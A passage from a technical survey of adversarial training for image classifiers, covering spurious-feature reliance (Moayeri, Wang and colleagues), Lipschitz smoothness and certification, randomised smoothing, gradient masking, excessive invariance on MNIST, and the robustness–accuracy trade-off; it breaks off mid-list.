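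In this experiment, a spurious feature made networks more robust. Several earlier papers had blamed adversarial examples on spurious features, which suggests that a robust network should use fewer of them. The experiment is contrived, as the researchers acknowledge, but it is evidence against this common view.

### Why the norm matters

Moayeri and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a linear model. The target is a weighted sum of some core features, plus noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but add no information about the target once the core features are known. The model predicts with weights θ, and the adversary can change the features by at most ε in some norm.

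The most that the adversary can change the prediction is ε‖θ‖_q, where ‖θ‖_q measures the size of the weights in the "dual" of the adversary's norm. Against an ℓ∞ adversary, it is the sum of the absolute weights. Against an ℓ2 adversary, it is the ordinary length of the weight vector. Against an ℓ1 adversary, whose changes may add up to at most ε, it is the largest single weight. With Gaussian data, the expected squared error under attack is

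$$L(\theta)=\left(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\right)\sigma_\theta^2+\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2$$

where σ_θ is the root mean square error without an attack. If ε is zero, the best weights are the true ones, and the spurious features get none. As ε grows, it becomes worthwhile to accept a larger σ_θ in return for smaller weights.

Suppose a spurious feature nearly duplicates a core feature. A weight of 1 on the core feature predicts about as well as a weight of ½ on each. Splitting the weight halves the damage an ℓ1 adversary can do and cuts the damage an ℓ2 adversary can do by 29%. It doesn't reduce the damage from an ℓ∞ adversary, which can alter both features by the full ε at once.

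The result for ℓ∞ depends on the scale of the features. If the spurious feature takes values three times as large as the core feature's, a weight of ⅓ on it contributes as much to the model's output as a weight of 1 on the core feature, but the ℓ∞ adversary can change the output only a third as much through it. Moayeri and colleagues find that, in general, training against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks increases reliance on spurious features whatever their scale, while ℓ∞ training does so only when the spurious features have a larger scale than the core ones.

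In their main example, two of the five features are core and three are spurious. They measure reliance on the spurious features as those features' share of the total squared weight. Under strong ℓ1 attacks, the weights become equal, so this share approaches three fifths. When they changed the data to break the spurious correlations, models that used all five features consistently degraded more than models restricted to the two core features.

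The analysis assumes unlimited training data and features that an adversary can alter separately. The second assumption holds fairly well for a bird and its background, but not for a colour cue that covers the bird itself.

### Backgrounds in twenty image classifiers

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks from Salman and colleagues' collection, ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s. Five of each were trained against ℓ2 attacks and five against ℓ∞ attacks, with different values of ε.

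One test used two versions of ImageNet-9 in which every object has a new background. The background comes from another picture of the same class in one version and from a picture of a random class in the other. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a network depends on backgrounds. This gap was larger than the ordinary network's in nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks, but in only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones. The most extreme case was a ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 radius of 5, which lost 18.9% of its accuracy with random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

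For Waterbirds, each network was kept fixed and only a final linear layer was trained. All ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger accuracy gap between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary network did. The gaps on both datasets mostly grew with ε, so training with a small ε should do less harm.

Another test added noise to either the object or the background and compared how much accuracy fell. With ten broad classes, both kinds of adversarial training made networks relatively more sensitive to noise in the background. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, only ℓ2 training clearly did so. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the scale condition explains the difference. Many of the 1,000 classes have similar backgrounds, so a small change can make a background look typical of the wrong class.

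The results for ℓ2 training are consistent across tests and held for six other network designs. Those for ℓ∞ training are much weaker. On ImageNet-9, five of the ten networks showed the effect, which is what chance would give if the training made no difference. Some ℓ∞-trained networks seemed to depend less on backgrounds than ordinary ones, which Moayeri and colleagues say their theory doesn't explain.

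Their ObjectNet results are also less convincing than they look. The ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was lower for adversarially trained networks, while the same ratio for corrupted images was roughly constant. But the ObjectNet ratio could have fallen just because the networks were less accurate. On the logit axes used to calculate effective robustness, a trend line with a slope of 1 that passes through 76% on ImageNet and 35% on the shifted images also passes through 56% and 18%. Networks at these two points have ratios of 0.46 and 0.32, but both have zero effective robustness.

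Ordinary perturbations are too small to replace a background, but an adversary can target backgrounds with a perturbation shared across images. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use one perturbation for all the images from the same source. Pictures of animals on grass share the grass, while the animals differ in shape and position, so a shared perturbation should mainly affect the background. They trained networks on images whose backgrounds matched the class and tested them on images with random backgrounds. Accuracy was 72.6%, slightly higher than the 71.9% from ordinary training. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (2022) offers some theoretical support by proving, in a simplified setting, that shared perturbations limit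 how much a model's reliance on a spurious feature grows as that feature becomes more correlated with the label.

### A model in which the effect can reverse

In Moayeri and colleagues' linear model, ordinary training gives spurious features zero weight. Adversarial training can only increase that weight or leave it at zero, so the linear model could not have predicted that some networks would depend less on backgrounds after adversarial training. Real networks use backgrounds even after ordinary training, as the Waterbirds results show.

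In their 2026 paper simulating the Waterbirds problem, Wang and colleagues start from a classifier that already uses the spurious feature. They take their model of the data from *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation* (Wang and Wang, 2024). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ₁ when y = +1 and −μ₁ when y = −1. The spurious feature has mean μ₂ or −μ₂, and the sign of this mean matches the label with probability ζ. If ζ is 0.5, the spurious feature carries no information about the label. If ζ is 0.95, the sign fails to match the label in one example out of 20.

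The separability m of a feature measures how far apart its two clusters are compared with their spread. For a feature that is a single number, m is the squared mean divided by the variance. A classifier that used only the core feature would be 84% accurate if m = 1 and 98% accurate if m = 4. Because the core feature is noisy, the best classifier for the training data also puts some weight on the spurious feature.

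Separability strongly affects accuracy even without an adversary. Wang and Wang set ζ to 0.999 and tested on data where the spurious feature predicts the correct label only half the time. Accuracy was 52.8% when the core feature had m = 2 and the spurious feature had m = 5, but 97.0% when the values were swapped.

Real adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change whenever the model does. Wang and colleagues therefore use a two-stage proxy:

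1. Find the best linear classifier for the clean training data.
2. Move every training example by ε in the direction that most hurts this classifier, then find the best linear classifier for the moved data.

They test the second classifier on clean data. If its weights are w, its accuracy in a group of examples with mean μ (after flipping signs so that the label is +1) is

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^{\top}w}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}\right)$$

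where Σ is the covariance of the features, and Φ is the same normal probability as in the earlier formula for Gaussian noise. (The expanded version printed as the paper's Corollary 7 has a misplaced bracket and can give accuracies above 100%.)

### A worked case

Let both features be single numbers with variance 1 and means of size 1, so m₁ = m₂ = 1, and let ζ = 0.7. If the core feature has weight 1 and the spurious feature has weight r, the formula gives Φ((1 + r)/√(1 + r²)) for the majority, where the two features agree, and Φ((1 − r)/√(1 + r²)) for the minority.

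Training accuracy is 0.7 times the accuracy in the majority plus 0.3 times the accuracy in the minority. It is highest at r = 0.215, where accuracy is Φ(1.188) = 88.3% in the majority and Φ(0.768) = 77.9% in the minority.

An ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 0.1 moves both features by 0.1 against the label. The mean of the core feature falls from 1 to 0.9, and that of the spurious feature falls from 1 to 0.9 in the majority and from −1 to −1.1 in the minority. The best r for the moved data is 0.181. On clean data, the classifier with this r gets Φ(1.162) = 87.7% of the majority and Φ(0.806) = 79.0% of the minority right. Average accuracy on data with equal numbers from each group rises from 83.1% to 83.4%.

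The same calculation with other values gives both gains and losses. All figures are percentages, before and after the perturbation.

| m₁ (core) | m₂ (spurious) | ζ | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 88.3 → 87.7 | 77.9 → 79.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 90.8 → 90.7 | 74.0 → 74.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.9 | 96.6 → 97.2 | 47.9 → 41.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 98.6 → 98.5 | 95.3 → 95.5 |

These cases fit the regimes that Wang and colleagues describe. When the bias is moderate, ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on the spurious feature over a wide range of separabilities. When the bias is strong, they reduce reliance if the core feature is easier to separate and increase it if the spurious feature is. The loss in that last case is much larger than any gain in the table.

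A rough way to see why is to compare the share of each feature's average signal that the perturbation removes. In the worked case, the spurious feature points the right way 70% of the time and the wrong way 30%, so its average signal is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A loss of 0.1 is a quarter of that, but only a tenth of the core feature's signal. In the third row, the spurious signal is 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6, so it loses only 6%, and the core feature now loses the larger share. This rule can fail near the break-even point. With m₁ = m₂ = 1 and ζ = 0.9, it predicts a gain for the minority, but the formula gives a loss of less than 0.1 points.

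An ℓ2 perturbation behaves differently because it mostly changes the feature with the larger weight. In the worked case that is the core feature, and an ℓ2 perturbation of comparable size lowers minority accuracy from 77.9% to 77.2%. Wang and colleagues found no consistent gains with ℓ2, in agreement with Moayeri and colleagues.

The experiments used only synthetic data drawn from the same Gaussian model. On these data, actual adversarial training, which computes new perturbations at every step, gave much the same pattern as the two-stage proxy. This supports using the proxy as a simplification for linear classifiers, but it isn't evidence that photographs behave like two Gaussian features.

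### Predicting the direction for a real task

To predict whether adversarial training will help, a practitioner needs to know which features are spurious and whether they will still correlate with the label in deployment. They also need to know how often each spurious feature matches the label in training, and how large a change reverses each feature, measured in the adversary's norm.

It is easy to count how often a spurious feature matches the label if someone has recorded the feature for each example. Separability is harder to measure. Wang and Wang argue that it is feasible to assess for real features, and their theory closely predicted how accuracy on Waterbirds changed with ζ, but Wang and colleagues describe separability as difficult to quantify in real data. Measuring separability also doesn't identify which feature is spurious. *FiLoRA* (2026) compared how well a model's internal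 features separated the labels when restricted to core or to spurious features, and found only modest differences.

When the groups are known, a more direct remedy is group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a network to minimise the loss in whichever group is worst. Sagawa and colleagues combined it with early stopping and reached 86.0% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training. Average accuracy was 93.2%. But the makeup of a group can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species within the Waterbirds minority, and the worst-group accuracy of one leading method, PDE, fell by about 34.7%.

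A practitioner without group labels can still collect examples in which the suspected cue and the label disagree, and compare the accuracy of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one on those examples. With 400 examples, the standard error of each network's accuracy is at most 2.5 percentage points, small enough for the comparison to detect a failure as large as the one in Waterbirds.

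## Does adversarial training make a learned function smooth?

Adversarial training flattens a function around its training examples. The smoothness argument depends on whether the function is also smooth at other inputs, and testing this requires a measure of smoothness.

### Global and local Lipschitz constants

The global Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

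holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. A local Lipschitz constant, at an input x with radius r, only has to satisfy the inequality when x′ is within r of x. On the interval from −10 to 10, for example, the function x² has a global constant of 20, because it is steepest at the ends. At x = 0 with radius 1, its local constant is only 1.

Both constants depend on the norm used to measure the change in the input. A function that adds up the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has a constant of 3,072 under ℓ∞ and about 55 under ℓ2.

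For a differentiable function, the global Lipschitz constant is the size of the gradient at the steepest point. Finding it exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, as *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes, so no known method is fast on every network, and researchers use bounds instead. The largest gradient found at sampled inputs gives a lower bound, since the steepest point may be elsewhere. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound, but *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of smoothness in heavily compressed language models, describes this bound as very loose. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and divides the second by 10, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but each layer has a constant of 10, so the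 upper bound is 100.

### From smoothness to robustness

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose that at some input the top score exceeds every other score by at least m, and that each of these gaps changes at a rate of at most L as the input moves. After the input moves a distance t, every gap is still at least m − Lt, which is positive when t < m/L. The classifier's answer therefore can't change within a distance of m/L from the original input. If m = 2 and L = 4, that distance is 0.5.

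Here L limits how fast the lead changes. If 4 is instead the limit for each score, the top score could fall at that rate while a rival rises just as fast, so the lead could shrink at a rate of 8 and the radius would be only 0.25. The limit only has to hold within a distance of m/L from the input.

A low Lipschitz constant alone is not evidence of robustness. Dividing all the scores by ten divides both the Lipschitz constant L and the margin m by ten, so the radius and every answer stay the same.

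### Robust classifiers that aren't smooth

The converse fails, even in one dimension. Suppose every example of one class lies at −1 or below and every example of the other at 1 or above. A step function scores negative inputs −1 and all others +1, and the classifier uses the sign of the score. No change smaller than 1 can alter any example's label. But the score jumps at zero, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. A ramp that rises steadily from −1 to 1 between the two classes gives the same labels and has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

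Adversarial training can even favour the step over the ramp. If the score is the lead of the second class over the first and ε is 0.9, the worst logistic loss within ε of an example is 0.31 for the step and 0.64 for the ramp, because the ramp's score shrinks to 0.1 at the edge of the ball. To match the step without larger scores, the ramp would need a slope of 10. Adversarial training can therefore make a function steeper in the gap between classes while flattening it around the examples.

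The scores can also be steep close to the data. If the correct class leads by 5 + sin(1000x), the lead never falls below 4, so the predicted class never changes and the loss stays below 0.02, but the slope of the lead reaches 1,000. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves the related result that a confident and correct prediction at an input does not limit the local Lipschitz constant there.

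This roughness does not harm a user who only needs the labels, but it could mislead someone who uses the scores, for instance to search for an input that scores higher.

### What each training method controls

Adversarial training limits the worst loss near the training examples. TRADES instead minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(p_\theta(x),\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

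Here p_θ(x) is the set of class probabilities that the network predicts, D measures how much two such sets differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Virtual adversarial training uses the same kind of penalty. The penalty doesn't involve the correct label, so it also works on unlabelled examples. Goodfellow reports in his lecture that virtual adversarial training performed best in a thorough comparison of semi-supervised methods. Both methods control predictions only within ε of the examples they train on, so the step function above would incur no penalty.

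Gradient penalties control even less, since they usually measure the slope only at the training examples. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) checks slightly beyond those examples by sampling a neighbour of each one and penalising the network if the ratio of output change to input change exceeds a target. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee that the network meets the target, and that in practice its true Lipschitz constant will be higher.

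Lipschitz-constrained layers do give a guarantee for all inputs. In ℓ2, the Lipschitz constant of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU has a constant of 1. If training keeps every layer's constant at 1 or below, the network's constant is also at most 1. Such a network can't represent the step function or anything close to it.

### Randomised smoothing

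It is also possible to build a smooth function from any finished classifier by adding noise. Kumar and colleagues used this idea to bound average accuracy under a distribution shift. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used it to certify the answer for a single image. Their smoothed classifier makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the original classifier on all of them, and returns the most common answer. If the top class wins with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the answer is constant within an ℓ2 radius of

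$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

This is the m/L certificate again. Let the score of a class be Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the probability that the classifier assigns a noisy copy of the input to that class. This score changes at a rate of at most 1/σ, however rough the original classifier is. The worst case is a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement, where moving a distance t towards it lowers the score by exactly t/σ. One class's lead over another therefore changes at a rate of at most 2/σ, and dividing the lead by 2/σ gives R.

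With σ = 0.5, the rate limit is 4, as in the worked example. If the top class wins on 84% of noisy copies and a single rival wins on the other 16%, the lead is 2 and the radius is again 0.5.

The probabilities are estimated from samples, as in Kumar and colleagues' method, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. On ImageNet, the best noise level for a radius of 0.5 gave about 49% certified accuracy and 67% accuracy on unaltered images. For a radius of 3, the figures fell to 12% and 44%. An ℓ2 radius of 1 allows one pixel value to change by 255 levels, or a thousand values to change by 8 levels each.

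The formula is also tight, because for any change longer than R, some classifier with the same p_A and p_B would give a different answer. Averaging makes the scores smooth but leaves the original network as rough as before.

### Functions that only look smooth

Tests that rely on gradients can mistake a rough function for a smooth one. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, shows this for CLEVER, a method that estimates a local Lipschitz constant from gradients at random points near an input. He takes a fragile network and first rounds every input number to a multiple of 1/255:

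$$h(x)=\frac{\lceil 255x\rceil}{255}$$

The rounding hardly affects the network's answers, because ordinary image files have about the same precision. But the rounded value is constant between steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and CLEVER gives the network a high robustness score. An attacker can still fool the network by changing pixel values by a few whole levels. CLEVER applies only to functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which rules out jumps, so Goodfellow also replaces the jumps with steep ramps. The narrower the ramps, the less likely CLEVER is to sample a point on one.

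Gradient masking is the general name for gradients that are zero, noisy or misleading. It made many of the defences counted by Gilmer and colleagues look strong. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER should usually escape small flat regions because it samples many points and uses scores from before the network's final squashing function. The paper treats layers that round their input as a separate problem.

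Gradient masking is common and can be unintentional. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven defences from a single conference that year relied on it. Adversarial training can also produce it if the attack takes only one gradient step. According to earlier work described in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), such training can settle on a network whose loss curves so sharply near each example that a straight-line approximation is unreliable. The network then withstands the attack used in training without being smooth. A simple check for masking is to test the network on adversarial examples made for a different one, since these don't depend on the masked gradient.

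### Separated classes and measured slopes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, asked whether a smooth function could classify real images accurately. If two nearly identical images had different labels, any accurate classifier would need a steep slope between them. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one of another class. The smallest distance was 0.737 on MNIST, 0.212 on CIFAR-10, 0.094 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.180 on a subset of ImageNet, after they set aside a few duplicate or very noisy images in the last two. The usual attack limits are 0.1, 0.031, 0.031 and 0.005 respectively. Each distance is more than twice the limit, so balls of that radius around images from different classes do not overlap.

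They then proved that a smooth, accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier scores each class by the distance from the input image to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and chooses the class with the lowest score. An image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other, so the correct class's score is lower than any other by at least 2. Moving the image by t changes its distance to any class by at most t, so each score changes at a rate of at most 1/r and the gap between two scores at a rate of at most 2/r. By the m/L certificate, the prediction is constant within distance r of the image.

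The proof uses the distance to every image that could belong to a class, including images nobody has collected. It shows that a suitable function exists but not that training can find it. On CIFAR-10, the separation means only that any two images from different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 levels in at least one colour value of one pixel, which is probably true of most pairs of photographs, whatever they show. It doesn't imply that a new image is closer to the training images of its own class than to those of other classes.

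To measure the smoothness of trained networks, Yang and colleagues searched within ε of each test image for the largest ratio of total change in the scores to ℓ∞ change in the image, then averaged these ratios. This average is the slope in the table. Accuracies are percentages, and robust accuracy is accuracy under ten steps of projected gradient ascent.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, slope | ImageNet subset, clean | ImageNet subset, robust | ImageNet subset, slope |
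|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 0.0 | 426 | 93.5 | 7.9 | 32,229 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7 | 21.3 | 29 | 88.5 | 62.1 | 887 |
| Local linearity penalty | 91.4 | 22.1 | 95 | 93.4 | 52.6 | 4,796 |
| Adversarial | 83.5 | 43.5 | 26 | 90.3 | 82.3 | 288 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0 | 43.7 | 28 | 92.3 | 79.9 | 2,145 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5 | 48.6 | 13 | 88.9 | 82.1 | 201 |

Adversarial training reduced the slope by a factor of 16 on CIFAR-10 and 112 on the ImageNet subset. The slope was measured on test images, so the function became smoother around images it had not trained on. Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy somewhat.

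Yang and colleagues conclude that smoother networks are mostly more robust, but there are large exceptions. On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty gave almost the same slope as adversarial training but half the robust accuracy. On the ImageNet subset, TRADES with β = 1 produced a network more than twice as steep as the gradient penalty did, but much more robust. This is possible because robustness also depends on the lead, which the measured slope does not take into account.

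On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had 93.5% robust accuracy on training images but only 43.5% on test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed this gap. Dropout also reduced the test slope from 13 to 8 and raised robust accuracy to 52.3% with TRADES at β = 6, but it increased the slope from 26 to 32 with plain adversarial training.

All these slopes come from searches that follow a gradient, so they are lower bounds, and masking could make a network look smoother than it is. Yang and colleagues reached similar conclusions about robustness with a second, different attack, which makes severe masking less likely. They measured slopes only within ε of natural images, so their results don't show how steep the networks are in the gaps between classes.

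*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes upper bounds on local constants, which masking can't distort. At every radius tested, from 1/256 to 1/2, a network trained with a penalty on the gradients of its scores had smaller upper bounds than an ordinary network and failed less often under attack. The certified radii averaged 6.14 times those from a trivial bound. These results support the link between smoothness and robustness, but the experiment didn't include an adversarially trained network.

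### Noise inside the network

In *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), each layer of the network adds Gaussian noise to its input, both during training and in use, and the network learns how much to add. One penalty keeps the noise from shrinking to zero, and another discourages outputs that vary with the noise.

Hao and colleagues prove their theorem for a single layer that is steep only in a region of limited size. If the noise spreads inputs over a much larger region, the steep slopes are averaged with gentle ones, which lowers the largest slope. They prove that suitable noise exists, but not that training finds it, and they don't measure the Lipschitz constants of their trained networks.

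Three image classifiers gained 0.4 to 0.7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. For small networks that forecast air temperature, error on data from a shifted distribution fell in all nine comparisons, by 5% to 38%.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. In the main test described as adversarial, Hao and colleagues attacked the training images but measured accuracy on clean test images. They did measure error under attack for small networks on four tables of numerical data, and it fell in 34 of 36 comparisons. Some of that gain could come from gradient masking, because an attack that samples the noise only once gets an unreliable gradient. Without measured slopes, it is also unclear whether smoothness explains any of these gains. Hao and colleagues warn that a network with a low Lipschitz constant on its training distribution may not have one on test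 data.

### The case for building smoothness in

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, argue for certifying that a model is robust to input changes that are small in an ℓp norm, such as ℓ2 or ℓ∞. They see such robustness as a minimum requirement because a tiny perturbation carries no meaning, so a model that changes its answer in response to one must be relying on something no person would accept as a reason. They illustrate the general idea with a model that calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture.

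The tennis ball example shows the limits of the argument. A model that relies on tennis balls could still receive a robustness certificate, because a tennis ball is a robust cue, like the backgrounds that Moayeri and colleagues studied.

Their defence of norm balls is more convincing. A certificate needs an exact definition of which inputs count as similar, and nobody has one for images with the same meaning. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker could fool both networks at once. Norm balls can also cover larger changes such as rotations if they limit the angle instead of the change in pixels, much as Kumar and colleagues did with colour shifts.

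Mangal and colleagues think the most promising approach is to control the Lipschitz constant L during training. A user can then compute L once and certify each new answer with a single division. A leading general-purpose certifier could need five minutes per image on a small adversarially trained network, and still left at least a fifth of the images undecided. Mangal and colleagues also cite Leino's result that whenever classes are separated, some function has its decision boundary at a distance of exactly m/L from every input, so the simple certificate gives the full radius. Approximating that function takes a larger network than robustness alone requires.

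They report that the best certified accuracy from deterministic methods rose by more than 50% within a few years on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10. The comparison uses an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (0.14), about a third of the average distance that the mildest defocus blur moves a CIFAR-10 image.

Size is the main obstacle because any looseness in one layer's bound multiplies through all the others. Standard attention, the core operation of transformers, also has no finite Lipschitz constant. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) addresses this by limiting the weights throughout training. It tested robustness on a simpler network without attention, using 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The constrained network was about as accurate as an unconstrained one on clean images, and its accuracy fell more gradually as ℓ2 attacks grew stronger.

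## When is smoothness the wrong assumption, and what does it cost?

Near an example, a model can err by changing its answer when the correct label stays the same, or by keeping its answer when the correct label changes. Adversarial training reduces the first error but can cause the second, because it trains the model to give every point in the perturbation set the original example's label.

### Digits that change class inside the norm ball

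Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the two errors excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance. To produce the second, they looked for small edits that turn one MNIST digit into another. Their program takes a digit, say an 8, and slightly rotates and shifts training images of other digits to find the one closest to it. It then changes the 8's pixels to match that image as closely as a limit allows. One version limits how many pixels change, and another limits the change in each pixel to 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

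Forty people labelled the edited digits, which were mixed with normal ones. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 21 of 100 images at a limit of 0.3 and 37 of 100 at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand, the success rate at 0.4 was 88%.

The table shows how often two networks agreed with people, in per cent. The edited rows include only the successful edits.

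| Images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99 | 99 |
| Each pixel changed by at most 0.3 | 33 | 0 |
| Each pixel changed by at most 0.4 | 51 | 16 |
| A few pixels changed by any amount | 80 | 56 |

The second row covers only about 21 images, and even the ordinary network usually kept the old label on them. But the adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary one on every type of edit, including the two that exceeded its training limit.

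Even a network with a robustness certificate can give the wrong label when a small edit changes the correct one. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a proof that at least 87% of its answers on test images stay correct under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatic edits at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made edits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it relied on the assumption that the correct label never changes within the limit.

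Yang and colleagues found that MNIST training images of different classes are always at least 0.737 apart, but this does not make the limit of 0.3 safe. They measured distances only between images in the dataset, which is unlikely to include a digit halfway between a 3 and a 5. A small ε does not fully solve the problem either, since networks trained with ε below 0.1 still agreed with people less often on the edited digits than the ordinary network did.

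Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this error, because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and is hard for an adversary to change, but has little to do with being an 8. Adversarial training can make a network rely on such a cue, just as it can make one rely on the background rather than the bird. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack made networks' labels match people's more often, but with large ε these networks still did worse than the ordinary one.

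Robust networks for photographs mostly don't yet withstand changes large enough to alter how a person would label the image. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 per pixel, about three times the usual attack limit, reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. They also show that small objects are a problem for any fixed ℓ2 radius. Replacing a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple takes a change of ℓ2 size 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A network whose prediction stays the same under every change of that size will fail to recognise the pineapple.

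### Activity cliffs

In chemistry, the true function from structure to potency can be steep. An activity cliff is a pair of molecules with similar structures but very different potencies, often by a factor of 100 or more. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein, and one extra group of atoms can block the fit or create a new point of attachment. Two mirror-image molecules have the same atoms and bonds, but one may bind strongly and the other hardly at all.

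Chemists usually measure potency on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 100 is two units. Suppose two molecules are a distance t apart and differ by two units. A model with Lipschitz constant L can separate its predictions by at most Lt, so for at least one of the molecules it is wrong by

$$\frac{2-Lt}{2}$$

or more. If t = 0.1 and L = 5, the error is at least 0.75 units, or a factor of 5.6 in potency. More data can't reduce it. Adversarial training has the same effect if its perturbation set contains the edit that leads from one molecule to the other.

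Most small edits change potency much less than this, so smoothness is still a reasonable assumption for an unmeasured molecule. But the exceptions matter a lot to chemists, because they show which part of the molecule its potency depends on.

### A conflict between robustness and accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task where this loss is unavoidable, however good the training method.

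The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A strong feature equals y in 95% of examples and −y in the rest. There are also d = 10,000 weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = 3/√d = 0.03. One weak feature is almost useless, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An ℓ∞ adversary that can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, and their average then predicts the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature takes the values 1 and −1, so a change of 0.06 hardly affects it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

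No classifier can maximise both clean and robust accuracy here. Consider an attacked example of class +1 whose strong feature is +1. Its features follow the same distribution as those of an unattacked example of class −1 whose strong feature is misleading. A classifier can't tell the two apart, so whenever it gets the first right it gets the second wrong. Such attacked examples make up 95% of their class, and such unattacked examples make up only 5% of theirs, so robust accuracy is at most 95/5 = 19 times the clean error. If clean accuracy is 99%, robust accuracy is at most 19%.

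The conflict arises only if the strong feature is imperfect and the adversary can make the weak features look like those of the other class. If η were 10/√d and ε were half of η, the average of the weak features would still be five standard deviations on the correct side after an attack, and the conflict would almost disappear. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge implicitly assuming that no classifier is both robust and very accurate.

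*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that under its own definition these attacks don't produce proper adversarial examples. After a typical attack on an example whose strong feature is correct, the evidence favours the other class by more than three million to one, which supports the objection. A classifier that keeps its original answer is ignoring a change in the evidence, which is close to the error that people exposed in the MNIST experiment. The theorem therefore shows that robustness reduces accuracy when the perturbation set is large enough to erase real information, but not that this happens with photographs at the usual ε. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off for photographs is "not intrinsic". Tsipras and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks may get their accuracy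 from fragile features, and will lose some of it when adversarial training removes those features.

They also found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST. As they added examples, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered accuracy. We would expect this from an assumption that is roughly right, since it helps most when there is too little data to learn the exact pattern.

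### How many parameters does a smooth fit need?

Smoothness can also require a bigger model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any model that fits noisy data too well. For n training points in d dimensions and a model with p parameters, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is at least of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

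up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise. The result has four conditions:

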